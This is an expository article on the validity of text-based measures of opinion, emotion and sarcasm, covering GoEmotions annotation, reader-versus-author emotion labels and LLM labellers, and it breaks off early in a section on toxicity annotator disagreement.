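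Fang and colleagues compared each party's average stance score with the survey answers of people who had voted for it and found almost no relationship (rank correlation −0.09). This is a demanding test, partly because the tweets and the survey answers come from different people. Also, only about one in nine tweets in a random sample favoured traditional roles, so a party's average may mostly reflect how the model scored irrelevant tweets.

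*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) avoided the first of these problems by comparing texts and answers from the same source. In the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, 348 participants, many of them organisations, answered a questionnaire and also submitted a text. The language model Qwen3.5 scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI. Its scores were almost identical across five runs, with a reliability above 0.99, but they correlated only weakly with the questionnaire answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

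Some of the gap arises because the prompt measured how prominent a concern was in the text, while the questionnaire measured how strong it was. A participant who had already ticked "very concerned" about safety might use the text to discuss something else. But the gap also varied with who was writing. Business associations expressed about one point more concern on the scale in their texts than in their answers, while public authorities showed a smaller or opposite difference. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that participants adapt public statements to their audience, though they don't claim to have measured motives.

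Comparing text-based measures with one another can't replace comparing them with survey answers. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used three automatic methods to track people's stances while an AI tried to persuade them. The methods correlated with each other at 0.55 to 0.73. But changes in the scores a GPT model gave each person's messages correlated only modestly with the change that person reported in a survey, and changes in scores based on numerical representations of the text showed no significant correlation.

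Researchers are starting to run polls by inferring people's views from their tweets. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, had a language model read Twitter accounts from before the 2020 US election and fill in survey-like details for each user, including how the person would vote. The model's labels tended to agree with those of human raters. The method then adjusts the results to match the makeup of the population, which can correct for having too many young people in the sample but not for conservatives whom both the model and the human raters mistake for liberals.

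## How GoEmotions turned several readings into one set of labels

Emotion datasets also depend on people guessing a writer's state of mind from a short text. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 English Reddit comments for *GoEmotions* and had annotators identify the emotions each writer was expressing. Annotators could choose from 27 emotions, such as admiration, annoyance and grief, or pick "neutral". They didn't see who had written a comment or which subreddit (topic forum) it came from.

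All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India. Demszky and colleagues cite research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions in similar ways. But that research used recorded speech, and hearing anger in a voice is different from recognising sarcasm in a Reddit comment full of American slang. Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' background probably affects the labels.

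Annotators could choose several emotions, but the instructions told them to choose only those they were reasonably confident about. Demszky and colleagues report that 83% of comments have a single label, but that figure seems to describe individual answers. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) counted 207,814 usable answers in the raw data, of which 35,994 (17%) had more than one label and the other 83% had one. A comment can still receive three different labels if three annotators each choose only one.

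### Choosing the comments and the emotions

A random sample of Reddit comments would contain few examples of grief or remorse, so Demszky and colleagues trained a pilot model on 2,200 labelled comments and used it to balance the collection. They dropped subreddits with too many neutral comments, or too few positive, negative or ambiguous ones. They then used the model to predict an emotion for every remaining comment, and discarded some of the comments with common emotions.

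Across subreddits, this raised the average share of negative comments from 19% to 27%. The frequency of an emotion in GoEmotions therefore does not estimate its frequency on Reddit. The pilot model's mistakes could also affect which comments were included. For example, if it misclassified quiet grief as a more common emotion, the balancing would have removed some of those comments. Even after balancing, admiration was 30 times as frequent as grief.

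During two pilot rounds, Demszky and colleagues also removed boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness from the list of emotions because annotators rarely chose them or didn't agree on them. They acknowledge that this partly explains the agreement in the final dataset. As a result, a comment expressing boredom has to get some other label, quite possibly "neutral".

### What "neutral" covers

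GoEmotions instructed annotators to choose "neutral" when they were not certain that a comment expressed any emotion. The label therefore covers both comments with no emotion and comments whose emotion the annotator couldn't identify. It makes up 26% of all labels.

Suppose five people label the kettle post. One chooses "annoyance", one "amusement" and one "disgust". The other two can't tell what the writer feels, so they choose "neutral". "Neutral" is the only label with two votes, so it becomes the gold label, although three of the five people saw an emotion.

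*Context Unlocks Emotions* (Yang, Kommineni and colleagues, 2023) gives some real examples. "Noooo not the booze" is labelled neutral, but it could express disappointment from someone who has just spilled a drink, or come from someone who would prefer a soda. "Calm down bro" is also labelled neutral, but could express annoyance or concern. These alternatives are Yang and colleagues' own readings, so they show that the comments are ambiguous but don't show that "neutral" is wrong.

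The form had a separate checkbox for very unclear comments, but annotators used it in only 1.6% of answers. Some never ticked it, and one ticked it about 13% of the time. A comment that one person marked as unclear might have been "neutral" to another.

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, uses "neutral" differently, for texts that express none of the emotions on its list. The English part has no "disgust" label, so by this definition an English text that expresses only disgust is neutral.

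### How two votes make a label

Three people labelled each comment, and if no two of them shared a label, two more people labelled it. Demszky and colleagues report that at least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but this figure includes the labels from the added annotators.

The raw data contain 211,225 answers. Three answers per comment would total about 174,000, so roughly 18,600 comments, or 32%, must have needed the two extra annotators. Without those annotators, the agreement figure would have been about 68%.

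Some of this agreement could also be due to chance. Suppose annotators ignored the comments and each picked one label at random, choosing "neutral" 26% of the time and splitting the rest evenly among the 27 emotions.

| | Actual | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the first three annotators share a label | about 68% | 23% |
| At least two share a label after the extra annotators | 94% | 54% |

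The annotators clearly agreed much more often than they would have by chance, but the 94% figure makes their agreement look stronger than it was. At least three annotators shared a label for only 31% of comments.

For their models, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one annotator had chosen, and then every comment with no labels left. They kept 54,263 comments, or 93.5%. They published all the individual answers, including those for the excluded comments, which they recommend for studying ambiguous cases.

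When five people label a comment, a label needs only two votes, even if the other three people disagree. The rule can also produce a combination of labels that nobody chose. If two annotators see only anger, two see only sadness and one chooses "neutral", the comment gets the labels "anger" and "sadness". A user of the filtered data would probably think the comment expresses both.

Annotators sometimes see opposite feelings in the same comment. GoEmotions classes 12 of its emotions as positive, 11 as negative and four as ambiguous. Öhman and Mohammad found that 16% of the answers with several labels combined a positive emotion with a negative one, whereas about 40% would have done so if annotators had combined labels at random. The form grouped the emotions by sentiment, which may have discouraged such answers.

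Of the answers that named at least one emotion, 3.8% were mixed in this way. After the two-vote rule, 2.7% of the comments with an emotion label were mixed. Some of those comments may be mixed only because different people's answers were pooled, so more mixed answers may have been lost than the small drop suggests.

Researchers often convert emotion labels into a simple positive or negative score, which causes errors when the labels are mixed. Öhman and Mohammad tested this on another dataset, using tweets that people had separately judged to be positive or negative overall. Tweets with opposing emotion labels made up 9% of the total but 55% of the errors. This happens because you can't tell from a list of emotions which one matters more, as in "I'm furious about the delay, but thrilled we made it home."

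### Whether annotators can tell 27 emotions apart

Demszky and colleagues have better evidence for their labels than the 94% figure. They tested whether annotators use the 27 emotions as 27 distinct categories. If annotators chose between "anger" and "annoyance" more or less at random, for example, the two labels would carry no more information than one.

The test is called principal preserved component analysis, and it works like this:

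1. Leave out one annotator. For each comment that this person labelled, randomly split the other annotators' answers into two sets and average each set.
2. Look for weighted combinations of emotions, such as "anger minus annoyance", that vary together in the two sets. If X and Y are tables of the two sets of averages, with a row for each comment and a column for each emotion, these combinations are the eigenvectors of XᵀY + YᵀX.
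3. Check whether the left-out annotator's answers correlate with everyone else's on each combination, after allowing for the combinations already found.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and test whether the correlations are consistently above zero.

All 27 combinations passed the test easily. In an earlier study of emotion in speech, only 12 of 30 categories could be told apart. So the GoEmotions annotators shared some fine distinctions, which is a good reason not to dismiss the longer list as arbitrary.

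But a distinction can be statistically significant and still weak, especially when annotators label an average of about 2,600 comments each. Cohen's kappa between two randomly chosen answers was 0.75 for gratitude and 0.56 for love, but 0.19 for annoyance, 0.14 for nervousness and 0.10 for grief. The analysis also left out comments labelled "neutral", so it doesn't test whether annotators agreed on when a comment expresses any emotion.

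It also cannot show that the writer felt the emotion, because it compares annotators only with one another. The words most strongly associated with gratitude were "thanks" and "thank", and those for amusement were "lol" and "haha". If every annotator labelled "Thanks a lot, genius" as gratitude, they would agree perfectly and the category would look very distinct, even though the writer was being sarcastic. Checking for this requires the writer's own account, but GoEmotions has only readers' labels, as Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021) point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*.

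Demszky and colleagues mainly conclude from the analysis that the labels are suitable for training a classifier. Some users of the dataset make broader claims. For example, *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era* (2025) credits the human labels with "high ground truth accuracy".

Demszky and colleagues' classifier did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary. Its F1 score was 0.86 for gratitude and 0.80 for amusement, but zero for grief, the rarest emotion. Its average was 0.46, and a later model described in *Emo Pillars* (2025) reached 0.55. Merging the emotions into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral raised the original classifier's average to 0.69, partly because confusing anger with annoyance no longer counted as a mistake.

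### The same emotion in different datasets

What counts as "fear" depends on the other labels available. GoEmotions has a separate label for nervousness, but the English annotators for BRIGHTER rated "fear/anxiety" as one category, which the published dataset calls "fear".

Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, tested how much such differences matter. They trained one language model on GoEmotions, BRIGHTER and XED (a dataset of film subtitles), with a separate output for each dataset's labels. They then applied all three outputs to the same texts. On 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER, the BRIGHTER output predicted fear in 70.8% and the GoEmotions output predicted it in 7.6%.

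The two outputs still ranked the texts in nearly the same order, from least to most fearful (a correlation of 0.90). They differed mainly in how fearful a text had to be before it was labeled as fear. Counting nervousness as fear hardly reduced the gap, so the missing word "anxiety" is not the main explanation.

How common a label is in training seems to matter more. A model that rarely sees the label "fear" in training learns to give it a low probability. Across 30 comparisons between datasets, adjusting for how common each label was in training halved the average difference in predicted probabilities. Balancing GoEmotions can therefore affect how much fear a model trained on it later finds in unrelated texts.

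For surprise, even the ranking of the texts differed between datasets, which no change of cut-off can fix. "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" was at the 77th percentile for surprise in the XED output and the 5th in the BRIGHTER output. But the datasets contain different kinds of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference comes from the definition of surprise, the annotators or the texts.

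The choice of dataset can reverse a finding. Human annotators found almost exactly the same amount of surprise in two collections of tweets, one from 2016 and one from 2017, that came from outside all three datasets. The BRIGHTER output showed more surprise in the 2016 tweets, while the XED output showed more in the 2017 tweets.

Users of a dataset can also change the boundaries between categories after labelling. Demszky and colleagues offer a version of GoEmotions with six emotions, in which "curiosity" and "confusion" become "surprise" and every positive emotion becomes "joy". *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses these six groups to turn the annotators' answers into soft labels for training, so an annotator who chose "curiosity" adds to the share for "surprise".

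### How annotators differ

A low agreement statistic doesn't show what the annotators disagreed about. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for patterns in the individual answers from GoEmotions, the English part of BRIGHTER, and a set of labels for Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants read the whole novel and then gave each of 1,677 passages, about a sentence long, up to three of eight emotion labels.

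Two of the assistants labelled most of the book. They entered the same emotion first for 42% of passages and shared at least one emotion for 62%, so much of their apparent disagreement was partial agreement.

The rest also followed a pattern. When one assistant chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Both assistants combined the two labels more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the categories overlap.

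Fear and anticipation followed a different pattern. When one assistant chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, yet each assistant chose both for the same passage less often than expected by chance. Öhman and colleagues suggest that people read a passage about coming danger as either fear or anticipation. That's plausible, but the evidence is weak, because when one assistant chose anticipation, the other was no more likely than usual to choose fear.

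Öhman and colleagues compared the number of labels each GoEmotions annotator chose with the number other annotators chose for the same comments. Most annotators chose similar numbers, and half were within about 0.12 labels per comment of the others. A few chose many more, including one who averaged almost two extra labels per comment.

Annotators also drew different boundaries between similar emotions. One annotator might often choose anger and annoyance together but keep joy and excitement apart, even after allowing for how many labels they usually chose. Some of these differences would arise by chance. Comparing each annotator's habits in two random halves of their comments would show how many are real.

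### Blanks that look like disagreement

The remaining assistant labelled only 184 of the 1,677 Hemingway passages and left most of the others blank. The form had a separate "no emotion" option, so a blank didn't mean the passage had no emotion. An analysis that treats blanks as "no" will still count each one as a disagreement if someone else chose an emotion.

In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026), who first described these labels, measured agreement both ways. They treated one person's labels as predictions of another's and averaged the F1 score over the eight emotions.

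| Assistants compared | All passages | The 184 passages |
|---|---|---|
| The one who left blanks and the first of the others | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| The one who left blanks and the second of the others | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| The two who labelled most of the book | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Despite the scores of 0.08, this assistant didn't read the book very differently from the others. The published scores and the number of labels each person gave imply that each of the others also chose about three-quarters of this assistant's 200 labels. The others chose more than two of the eight emotions for a typical passage in this group, so only about 30% would match by chance if all eight were equally common.

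The higher scores aren't corrected estimates for the whole book. The two other assistants also agreed more on the 184 passages, so those passages were probably easier. Ohman and Koufakou think the blanks came from limited engagement with the task and treat them as missing answers.

A fixed list of emotions can also hide agreement. On one passage, an assistant chose anticipation and fear, while another chose none of the eight listed emotions and wrote "pessimism" in a box for other feelings. Measured on the eight emotions alone, the two answers have nothing in common, though they are arguably close.

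### Whether an emotion is present and how strong it is

For BRIGHTER's English data, 5 to 30 annotators per text rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), so researchers can separate disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about its strength.

Öhman and colleagues used entropy to measure disagreement about whether an emotion was present. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and rises as the split becomes more even. It averaged 0.46 for fear and anxiety but only 0.22 for anger. To measure disagreement about strength, they compared the ratings of people who had found the emotion present, on a scale from 0 for identical ratings to 1 for the largest possible distance. The averages were similar for all the emotions, between 0.17 and 0.22.

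People disagreed more about whether a text expressed fear than about whether it expressed anger, but whichever emotion they saw, they disagreed about its strength to a similar degree. The gap may partly reflect how common each emotion is in these texts, since it's easy to agree that most texts aren't angry if anger is rare.

BRIGHTER's rule for final labels combines presence and strength again. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators gave it a rating above zero and the average rating is above 0.5. Suppose ten people rate a text for fear:

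| Ratings | Average | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Five people give 1, five give 0 | 0.5 | No fear |
| Two people give 3, eight give 0 | 0.6 | Fear |

Half of the annotators see fear in the first text and only a fifth see it in the second, yet only the second gets the fear label. The rule is defensible if strong reactions should count for more, but the label then no longer shows what most people perceived. Muhammad and colleagues define their target emotion as the one most people think the speaker might have felt, and they say it may differ from what the speaker really felt.

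The form also seems to affect how often people mark more than one emotion in a text. In the English training and test texts of BRIGHTER, 47% to 49% have more than one final label, compared with 17% of individual answers in GoEmotions. Rating each emotion separately may prompt people to consider feelings they would not have picked from a list of 27. But the texts and the rules for final labels also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the layout alone.

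### What vote shares leave out

Soft labels would avoid many of these problems because they keep the share of annotators who chose each emotion, but they don't record which annotator chose which. Öhman and colleagues show this with three sets of answers to the same imaginary passage.

| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Share for fear | Share for anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
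| Fear | Fear | Anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | Left blank | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the top row, one person sees anticipation as well as fear, and another sees no emotion. In the middle row, everyone sees exactly one emotion but disagrees about which. Someone who has only the shares can't tell whether the passage expresses a mixture of emotions or readers understood it differently. The two-vote rule from GoEmotions would label the passage "fear" in every case.

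The shares in the bottom row depend on treating the blank as a "no". Leaving the blank out changes them to 1 for fear and 1/2 for anticipation, so whoever calculates the shares has to know what a blank means.

The shares are enough for a researcher who only wants to know how many readers see fear in a passage, as long as the researcher handles any blanks properly. A researcher studying mixed emotions needs the individual answers. Both GoEmotions and BRIGHTER publish them, but only GoEmotions gives each annotator an identifier that stays the same across texts. In BRIGHTER, researchers can see which emotions an annotator combined in one text, but not whether that person does so regularly.

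## Emotions as readers label them and as writers report them

GoEmotions contains readers' guesses about what Reddit users felt, and nobody asked the users. Researchers call a label first-party if it comes from the text's author and third-party if it comes from any other reader. Most emotion datasets have only third-party labels, which are cheaper and easier to collect.

"Emotion recognition" can mean recognising four different things, which Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, keep apart. Suppose the author of the kettle post volunteers at a harbour:

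| Construct | The kettle post | Who can report it |
|---|---|---|
| What the writer felt | Exhaustion after a long night | The writer |
| What the writer meant to express | Dry amusement | The writer |
| What a reader infers about the writer | Contempt for refugees | Any reader |
| What a reader feels | Anger | That reader |

"Amusement" and "contempt" could both be correct labels for this post, because they are answers to different questions. Asking the writer won't settle which label to use until someone decides whether it should describe what the writer felt or what they expressed.

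### 729 posts labelled by their authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared first-party and third-party labels directly. They had 123 people in the United States upload their own social media posts from the past year and tick every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the same 28 options as GoEmotions. This produced 729 labelled posts, a little over half with images.

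Six readers then labelled screenshots of each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. For each emotion, Li and colleagues compared each group's majority answer with the author's.

| Majority answer of | Precision (share of the group's labels that the author had also chosen) | Recall (share of the author's labels that the group found) | Macro F1 |
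|---|---|---|---|
| Similar readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Dissimilar readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Cohen's kappa with the writers' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. It was highest for emotions like anger and love, and lowest for realization, relief and approval.

All three scores in the table are averages over the emotions, which is what "macro" means. Suppose there are only two emotions:

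| Emotion | Posts where the author chose it | Found by readers | Wrongly added by readers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Grief | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

Macro F1 is the average of the two emotions' F1 scores, 0.80 and 0.25, or about 0.53. Pooling the readers' answers for both emotions before calculating F1 would give 0.78. Macro F1 gives a few posts about grief as much weight as a hundred about joy, so a macro F1 of 0.32 doesn't mean that readers got a third of the posts right.

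A long list with near-synonyms also lowers scores, because readers who tick "excitement" when the author ticked "joy" score nothing. But many of the mismatches were between quite different emotions. When Li and colleagues merged the labels into seven broad groups, macro F1 rose only to 0.47 for similar readers, 0.45 for dissimilar readers and 0.54 for the models.

The models beat the readers by finding more of the authors' emotions, but their labels were no more precise than those of similar readers. The models tended to select more emotions than the authors did and hardly ever chose "neutral". The authors labelled about 46 posts neutral, compared with about 30 for a majority of the readers and about one for a majority of the models. The posts that readers labelled neutral often weren't the ones the authors had, since F1 for this label was low in every group.

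### Readers who agree and still miss

Readers' labels can score poorly against the author's own report for two reasons. Readers may guess inconsistently, in which case adding more of them should help. Or they may share an interpretation that the author doesn't, and then a larger panel will only make the wrong label look more certain.

Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, give an example of how readers infer emotions that a text doesn't name. "The tyrant passed away" suggests relief, and "my dog passed away" suggests sadness. Readers infer these emotions from what they know about tyrants and dogs, and most writers would presumably agree with the readers' interpretations.

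To test this, they had people complete sentences such as "I felt pride when..." with an event from their own lives, which produced 6,600 descriptions. They removed the emotion words from 1,200 of these and showed each description to five readers, who chose one of twelve emotions or "no emotion".

Troiano and colleagues found that two readers agreed with each other only two percentage points more often than a reader agreed with the writer, with no difference in F1. They conclude that readers' labels are reliable. This qualifies the results of Li and colleagues, because it suggests that much of the mismatch between readers and writers comes from readers differing among themselves.

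Even unanimous readers can misidentify the writer's emotion. The numbering of the examples in Troiano and colleagues' paper implies that all five readers agreed on 262 texts, and that in 52 of these (20%) they chose an emotion other than the writer's. One person wrote about organising an aunt's funeral. All five readers chose sadness, but the writer had been describing pride. A dataset filtered for high agreement would keep this text and label it sadness, which is wrong as a record of the writer's emotion.

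Some of the 52 are probably not misreadings. Writers had to describe an event for an emotion they were given, and everyone could choose only one emotion. One writer described surprise with "got a dog for my birthday", but the five readers who chose joy may well have been right too.

The texts were also easier than ordinary posts in one respect, because people wrote them to explain to a stranger why they had felt something. Bagdon and colleagues instead collected 7,200 published posts, each with text and an image, from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. These people described the event behind each post, the emotions the event had caused and the emotions the post expressed. Three readers then tried to reconstruct these answers for 1,440 of the posts.

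The gap was clearer here. When readers chose from six emotions, their labels matched each other's with an F1 of 0.57 and those of the post's author with an F1 of 0.47. Taking the majority label of three readers raised agreement with the author only to 0.48. If each reader were right 47% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 56% of the time. So readers tended to miss the author's emotion on the same posts.

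One reason readers got the emotion wrong is that they often didn't know what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues used a language model to compare the writer's description of the event with each reader's. Readers identified the emotion with an F1 of 0.61 in the quarter of cases where the descriptions were most alike, and 0.34 in the quarter where they were least alike. Readers' descriptions also resembled one another's more than they resembled the writer's. A model trained on the writers' descriptions of events scored 0.60, against 0.51 for one trained on the posts, which suggests that some of the necessary information was missing from the posts.

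#### Agreement among the models

Li and colleagues report that all the models gave the same yes-or-no answer about an emotion 84% of the time, compared with 70% for people. Most of this agreement is about emotions that are absent, so it would be high even by chance. If annotators each ticked two of the 28 options at random, five annotators would all agree about a given option 69% of the time, and six would all agree 64% of the time.

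A better measure is how strongly each annotator's answers correlate with the average of the others, and the models generally agreed more than people did by that measure too. But when most of the models marked an emotion, the author had chosen it only 38% of the time, averaged over emotions. The five models were probably trained on much the same text, so their labels aren't independent. A team that checked its labels with a second model could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

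### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Sarcasm offers a simpler test because the label is yes or no. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and had them explain the sarcasm and rewrite the tweet without it. One tweet thanked a writer for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings!" The person who posted it explained that the writer had accused them, in front of an audience, of lying about having a flight to catch, which a stranger reading the tweet couldn't know.

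The finished dataset has 4,484 tweets, of which 777 are sarcastic. For a test on 459 of them, three readers judged each tweet and the majority decided:

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they thought were sarcastic were not meant that way. Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party labels for sarcasm should not be trusted.

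The paper's own figures support a milder conclusion. Kappa was only 0.36 to 0.39 between individual readers, but 0.51 between the tweets' writers and the readers' majority. Some of that increase is expected because a majority is steadier than one person, but by a rough calculation, a fourth reader would match the majority of the other three at only about 0.43. The writers therefore agreed with the readers at least as well as another reader would have. Much of the mismatch could come from using just three readers, and a larger panel might recover more of the intended sarcasm. These tweets may also have been easier than most, since the writers picked their own examples and a linguist removed those with unclear explanations.

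Sarcasm models did much worse. Systems that scored up to 0.874 on older datasets reached an F1 of at most 0.364 on this one, where labeling every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.3. F1 falls when sarcasm is rarer, but that can't fully explain the drop, because one model scored 0.788 on a set of Reddit comments with a similar share of sarcasm and 0.286 here.

The Reddit labels came from a tag that users add to mark sarcasm, and other datasets relied on hashtags such as #sarcasm. None of the tweets in iSarcasm had such a hashtag. People who add one may be using a particular kind of sarcasm, perhaps the kind that readers would otherwise miss. The scores of 0.874 and 0.788 also came from much larger datasets, with about 27,000 tweets and 103,000 comments, so fewer training examples may explain some of the fall.

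### Readers who resemble the writer

If readers misread a writer's emotions because they lack the writer's background, people of the same age, gender and race might do better. In the study by Li and colleagues they did, but not by much. One comparison makes the advantage look larger than it is. The median F1 per post was 0.29 for the majority label of similar readers and zero for that of dissimilar readers, so on at least half the posts the dissimilar readers' majority label included none of the emotions the writer had chosen.

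Much of that contrast comes from combining votes and then taking a median. With 28 options, three readers can each identify a different one of the author's emotions, leaving none with a majority. When Li and colleagues scored each reader separately, the average F1 was 0.30 for similar readers and 0.28 for dissimilar ones. The difference was statistically significant but too small to be of much use to a benchmark builder. The study also had too few people in each group to show which of the three traits mattered.

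Troiano and colleagues found that gender and age had small effects on agreement, while ethnicity and education had no substantial effect. Readers who had been through a similar event were slightly worse at judging how the writer had seen the situation, for example how sudden or pleasant it was. Troiano and colleagues suggest that these readers may have relied on their own memories instead of the text.

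Telling the models the author's age, gender and race had a similarly small effect. It changed their F1 significantly, but the median per post stayed at about 0.4. A reader of the Edinburgh tweet needs to have heard about the book signing, and a friend of a different age and race is more likely to know about it than a stranger of the same age and race.

### The author's answer is a measurement too

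Li and colleagues' form asked writers which emotions a post expressed. Someone who felt miserable but wrote a cheerful post could correctly tick "joy", and a reader who chose "joy" would also be counted as correct. The study therefore tests how well readers recover what writers think they expressed. It doesn't test how well readers recover what writers felt, although Li and colleagues describe their results as evidence that readers can't reliably infer writers' private states, meaning their inner feelings and opinions.

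Bagdon and colleagues asked people which emotion they mainly felt and which they mainly expressed in their posts. The two differed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. Readers' F1 for the expressed emotion was 0.25 lower on posts where the two differed, though this figure is rough because there were few such posts. The 10% may be too low, because the researchers had asked each person for a post about an event that caused a particular emotion, which could have encouraged matching answers.

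Memory is another weakness. The posts that Li and colleagues collected could be up to a year old, and an author rereading one may partly read it as a stranger would. The task took 10 to 15 minutes for about six posts, including finding and uploading them, so authors had little time to consider 28 options.

Two of the researchers also checked the writers' own labels and flagged 9.2% as impossible to justify from the post. They kept these labels in the analysis, which seems right. The two researchers were readers too, so deleting the labels they couldn't understand would have overstated how well readers recognize writers' emotions. But some of the flagged labels were probably careless clicks.

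Li and colleagues could have estimated how many by asking the people who wrote the posts to label them again a month later. If writers matched their own earlier labels with an F1 of only 0.6, a reader's 0.32 would look less bad, because even a perfect reader could hardly match those labels better than the writers did.

Research on speech suggests that the timing of a self-report matters. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings with observers' ratings in two collections of recordings, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for none.

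| When speakers rated themselves | Calm or excited | Negative or positive |
|---|---|---|
| Right after speaking | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| After watching a recording of themselves | 0.56 | 0.78 |

El-Tawil and colleagues think the second group matched better because they had watched themselves from the outside. That's plausible, but the speakers in that group were also acting, and they rated a few seconds of speech instead of a whole monologue. If timing does matter, authors who label their old posts are more like the people who watched recordings of themselves, and readers' labels might match what authors felt when they posted even less closely.

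In the same study, a speech model trained on observers' labels scored 0.48 when predicting observers' ratings of how excited the speakers in the first collection were. It scored only 0.03 when predicting the speakers' own ratings. A benchmark with only observers' labels would not have revealed this gap.

### Newer language models

Li and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the gap remains in newer ones. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from people who had lived through them. Five observers read each of 500 of these accounts, and the study scored observers and models against the emotions the writers themselves reported.

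| | Negative emotions, macro F1 | Positive emotions, macro F1 | Positive emotions, F1 averaged over accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.449 | 0.470 | 0.615 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.513 | 0.499 | 0.490 |

Both models did better than the average observer on negative emotions. On positive emotions, they did slightly better when the average weighted every emotion equally, but clearly worse when it weighted every account equally. They often missed positive emotions such as gratitude and hope.

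These accounts were about 95 words long and written to describe an event, so they contained more information than most posts. Yet the macro F1 scores were only about 0.5. GPT-4o had helped people put their accounts together, and some of its phrasing could have made the texts easier for other models to classify.

On the posts with images, Bagdon and colleagues found that a small model trained on authors' labels scored 0.51, which was significantly better than individual readers but not significantly better than the majority label of three readers. First-party labels are worth collecting because training on them may help a model learn what authors tend to mean, but this training can't supply an event that the author left out of the post.

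### When a reader's guess is the right label

Third-party labels are still appropriate for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether an apology sounds sincere needs to know what customers infer, not what the employee who wrote it felt. Oprea and Magdy likewise recommend considering the audience's interpretations when detecting hate speech and the author's intention when measuring opinions. To study how frightening news coverage is, researchers need readers to report their own feelings, because neither the journalist nor a reader guessing what the journalist felt can provide that information.

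When labels are meant to measure how a post comes across, the readers who supply them should come from the audience in question. One writer in the study by Li and colleagues introduced a new pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Strangers found few emotional cues in it, but the writer's friends might have recognised all three emotions. Strangers' labels would be suitable for measuring how the post comes across to the public, but not to the people it was written for.

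A chatbot that offers emotional support has to respond to what its user feels, so labels assigned by other readers are a poor test of it. If someone writes "I'm fine" and five annotators agree on "neutral", a model that also answers "neutral" is scored as correct, even if the writer is upset.

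## Toxicity scores measured against the majority and against each annotator

Toxicity classifiers score how rude or abusive a comment seems to readers, so readers' labels are appropriate for testing them. But the usual test compares a classifier's output only with the majority label from the few people who rated each comment.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers with individual annotators rather than with the majority. Their main example is a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, with 4 to 10 annotators per comment.

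### Separating inconsistency from disagreement

The same annotator may call a comment toxic on Monday and harmless on Friday. If researchers count such changes as disagreement between annotators, the classifier looks worse than it is. Gordon and colleagues therefore use a four-step method to estimate each person's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they labelled the same comment many times without remembering earlier answers.

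1. Find cases where someone labelled the same comment twice. The Jigsaw data contain 100,696 repeated labels. Group the comments by how evenly their annotators split, and for each group calculate r, the share of repeats in which people contradicted themselves.
2. Calculate f, the chance that a single answer differs from the person's primary label. Two answers contradict each other when exactly one of them is off, so r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
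3. Correct the split. If a share s of annotators called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (s − f) / (1 − 2f), kept between 0 and 1.
4. Draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected split, and compare the classifier's one answer with each of them.

Suppose six of ten people called a comment toxic. People contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments in its group, so f is 17.6%. The corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%, so inconsistency explains some of the apparent disagreement but not most of it.

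Gordon and colleagues first applied this to an imaginary model that always returns the majority answer. The toxicity scores in the table are ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The other rows show accuracy.

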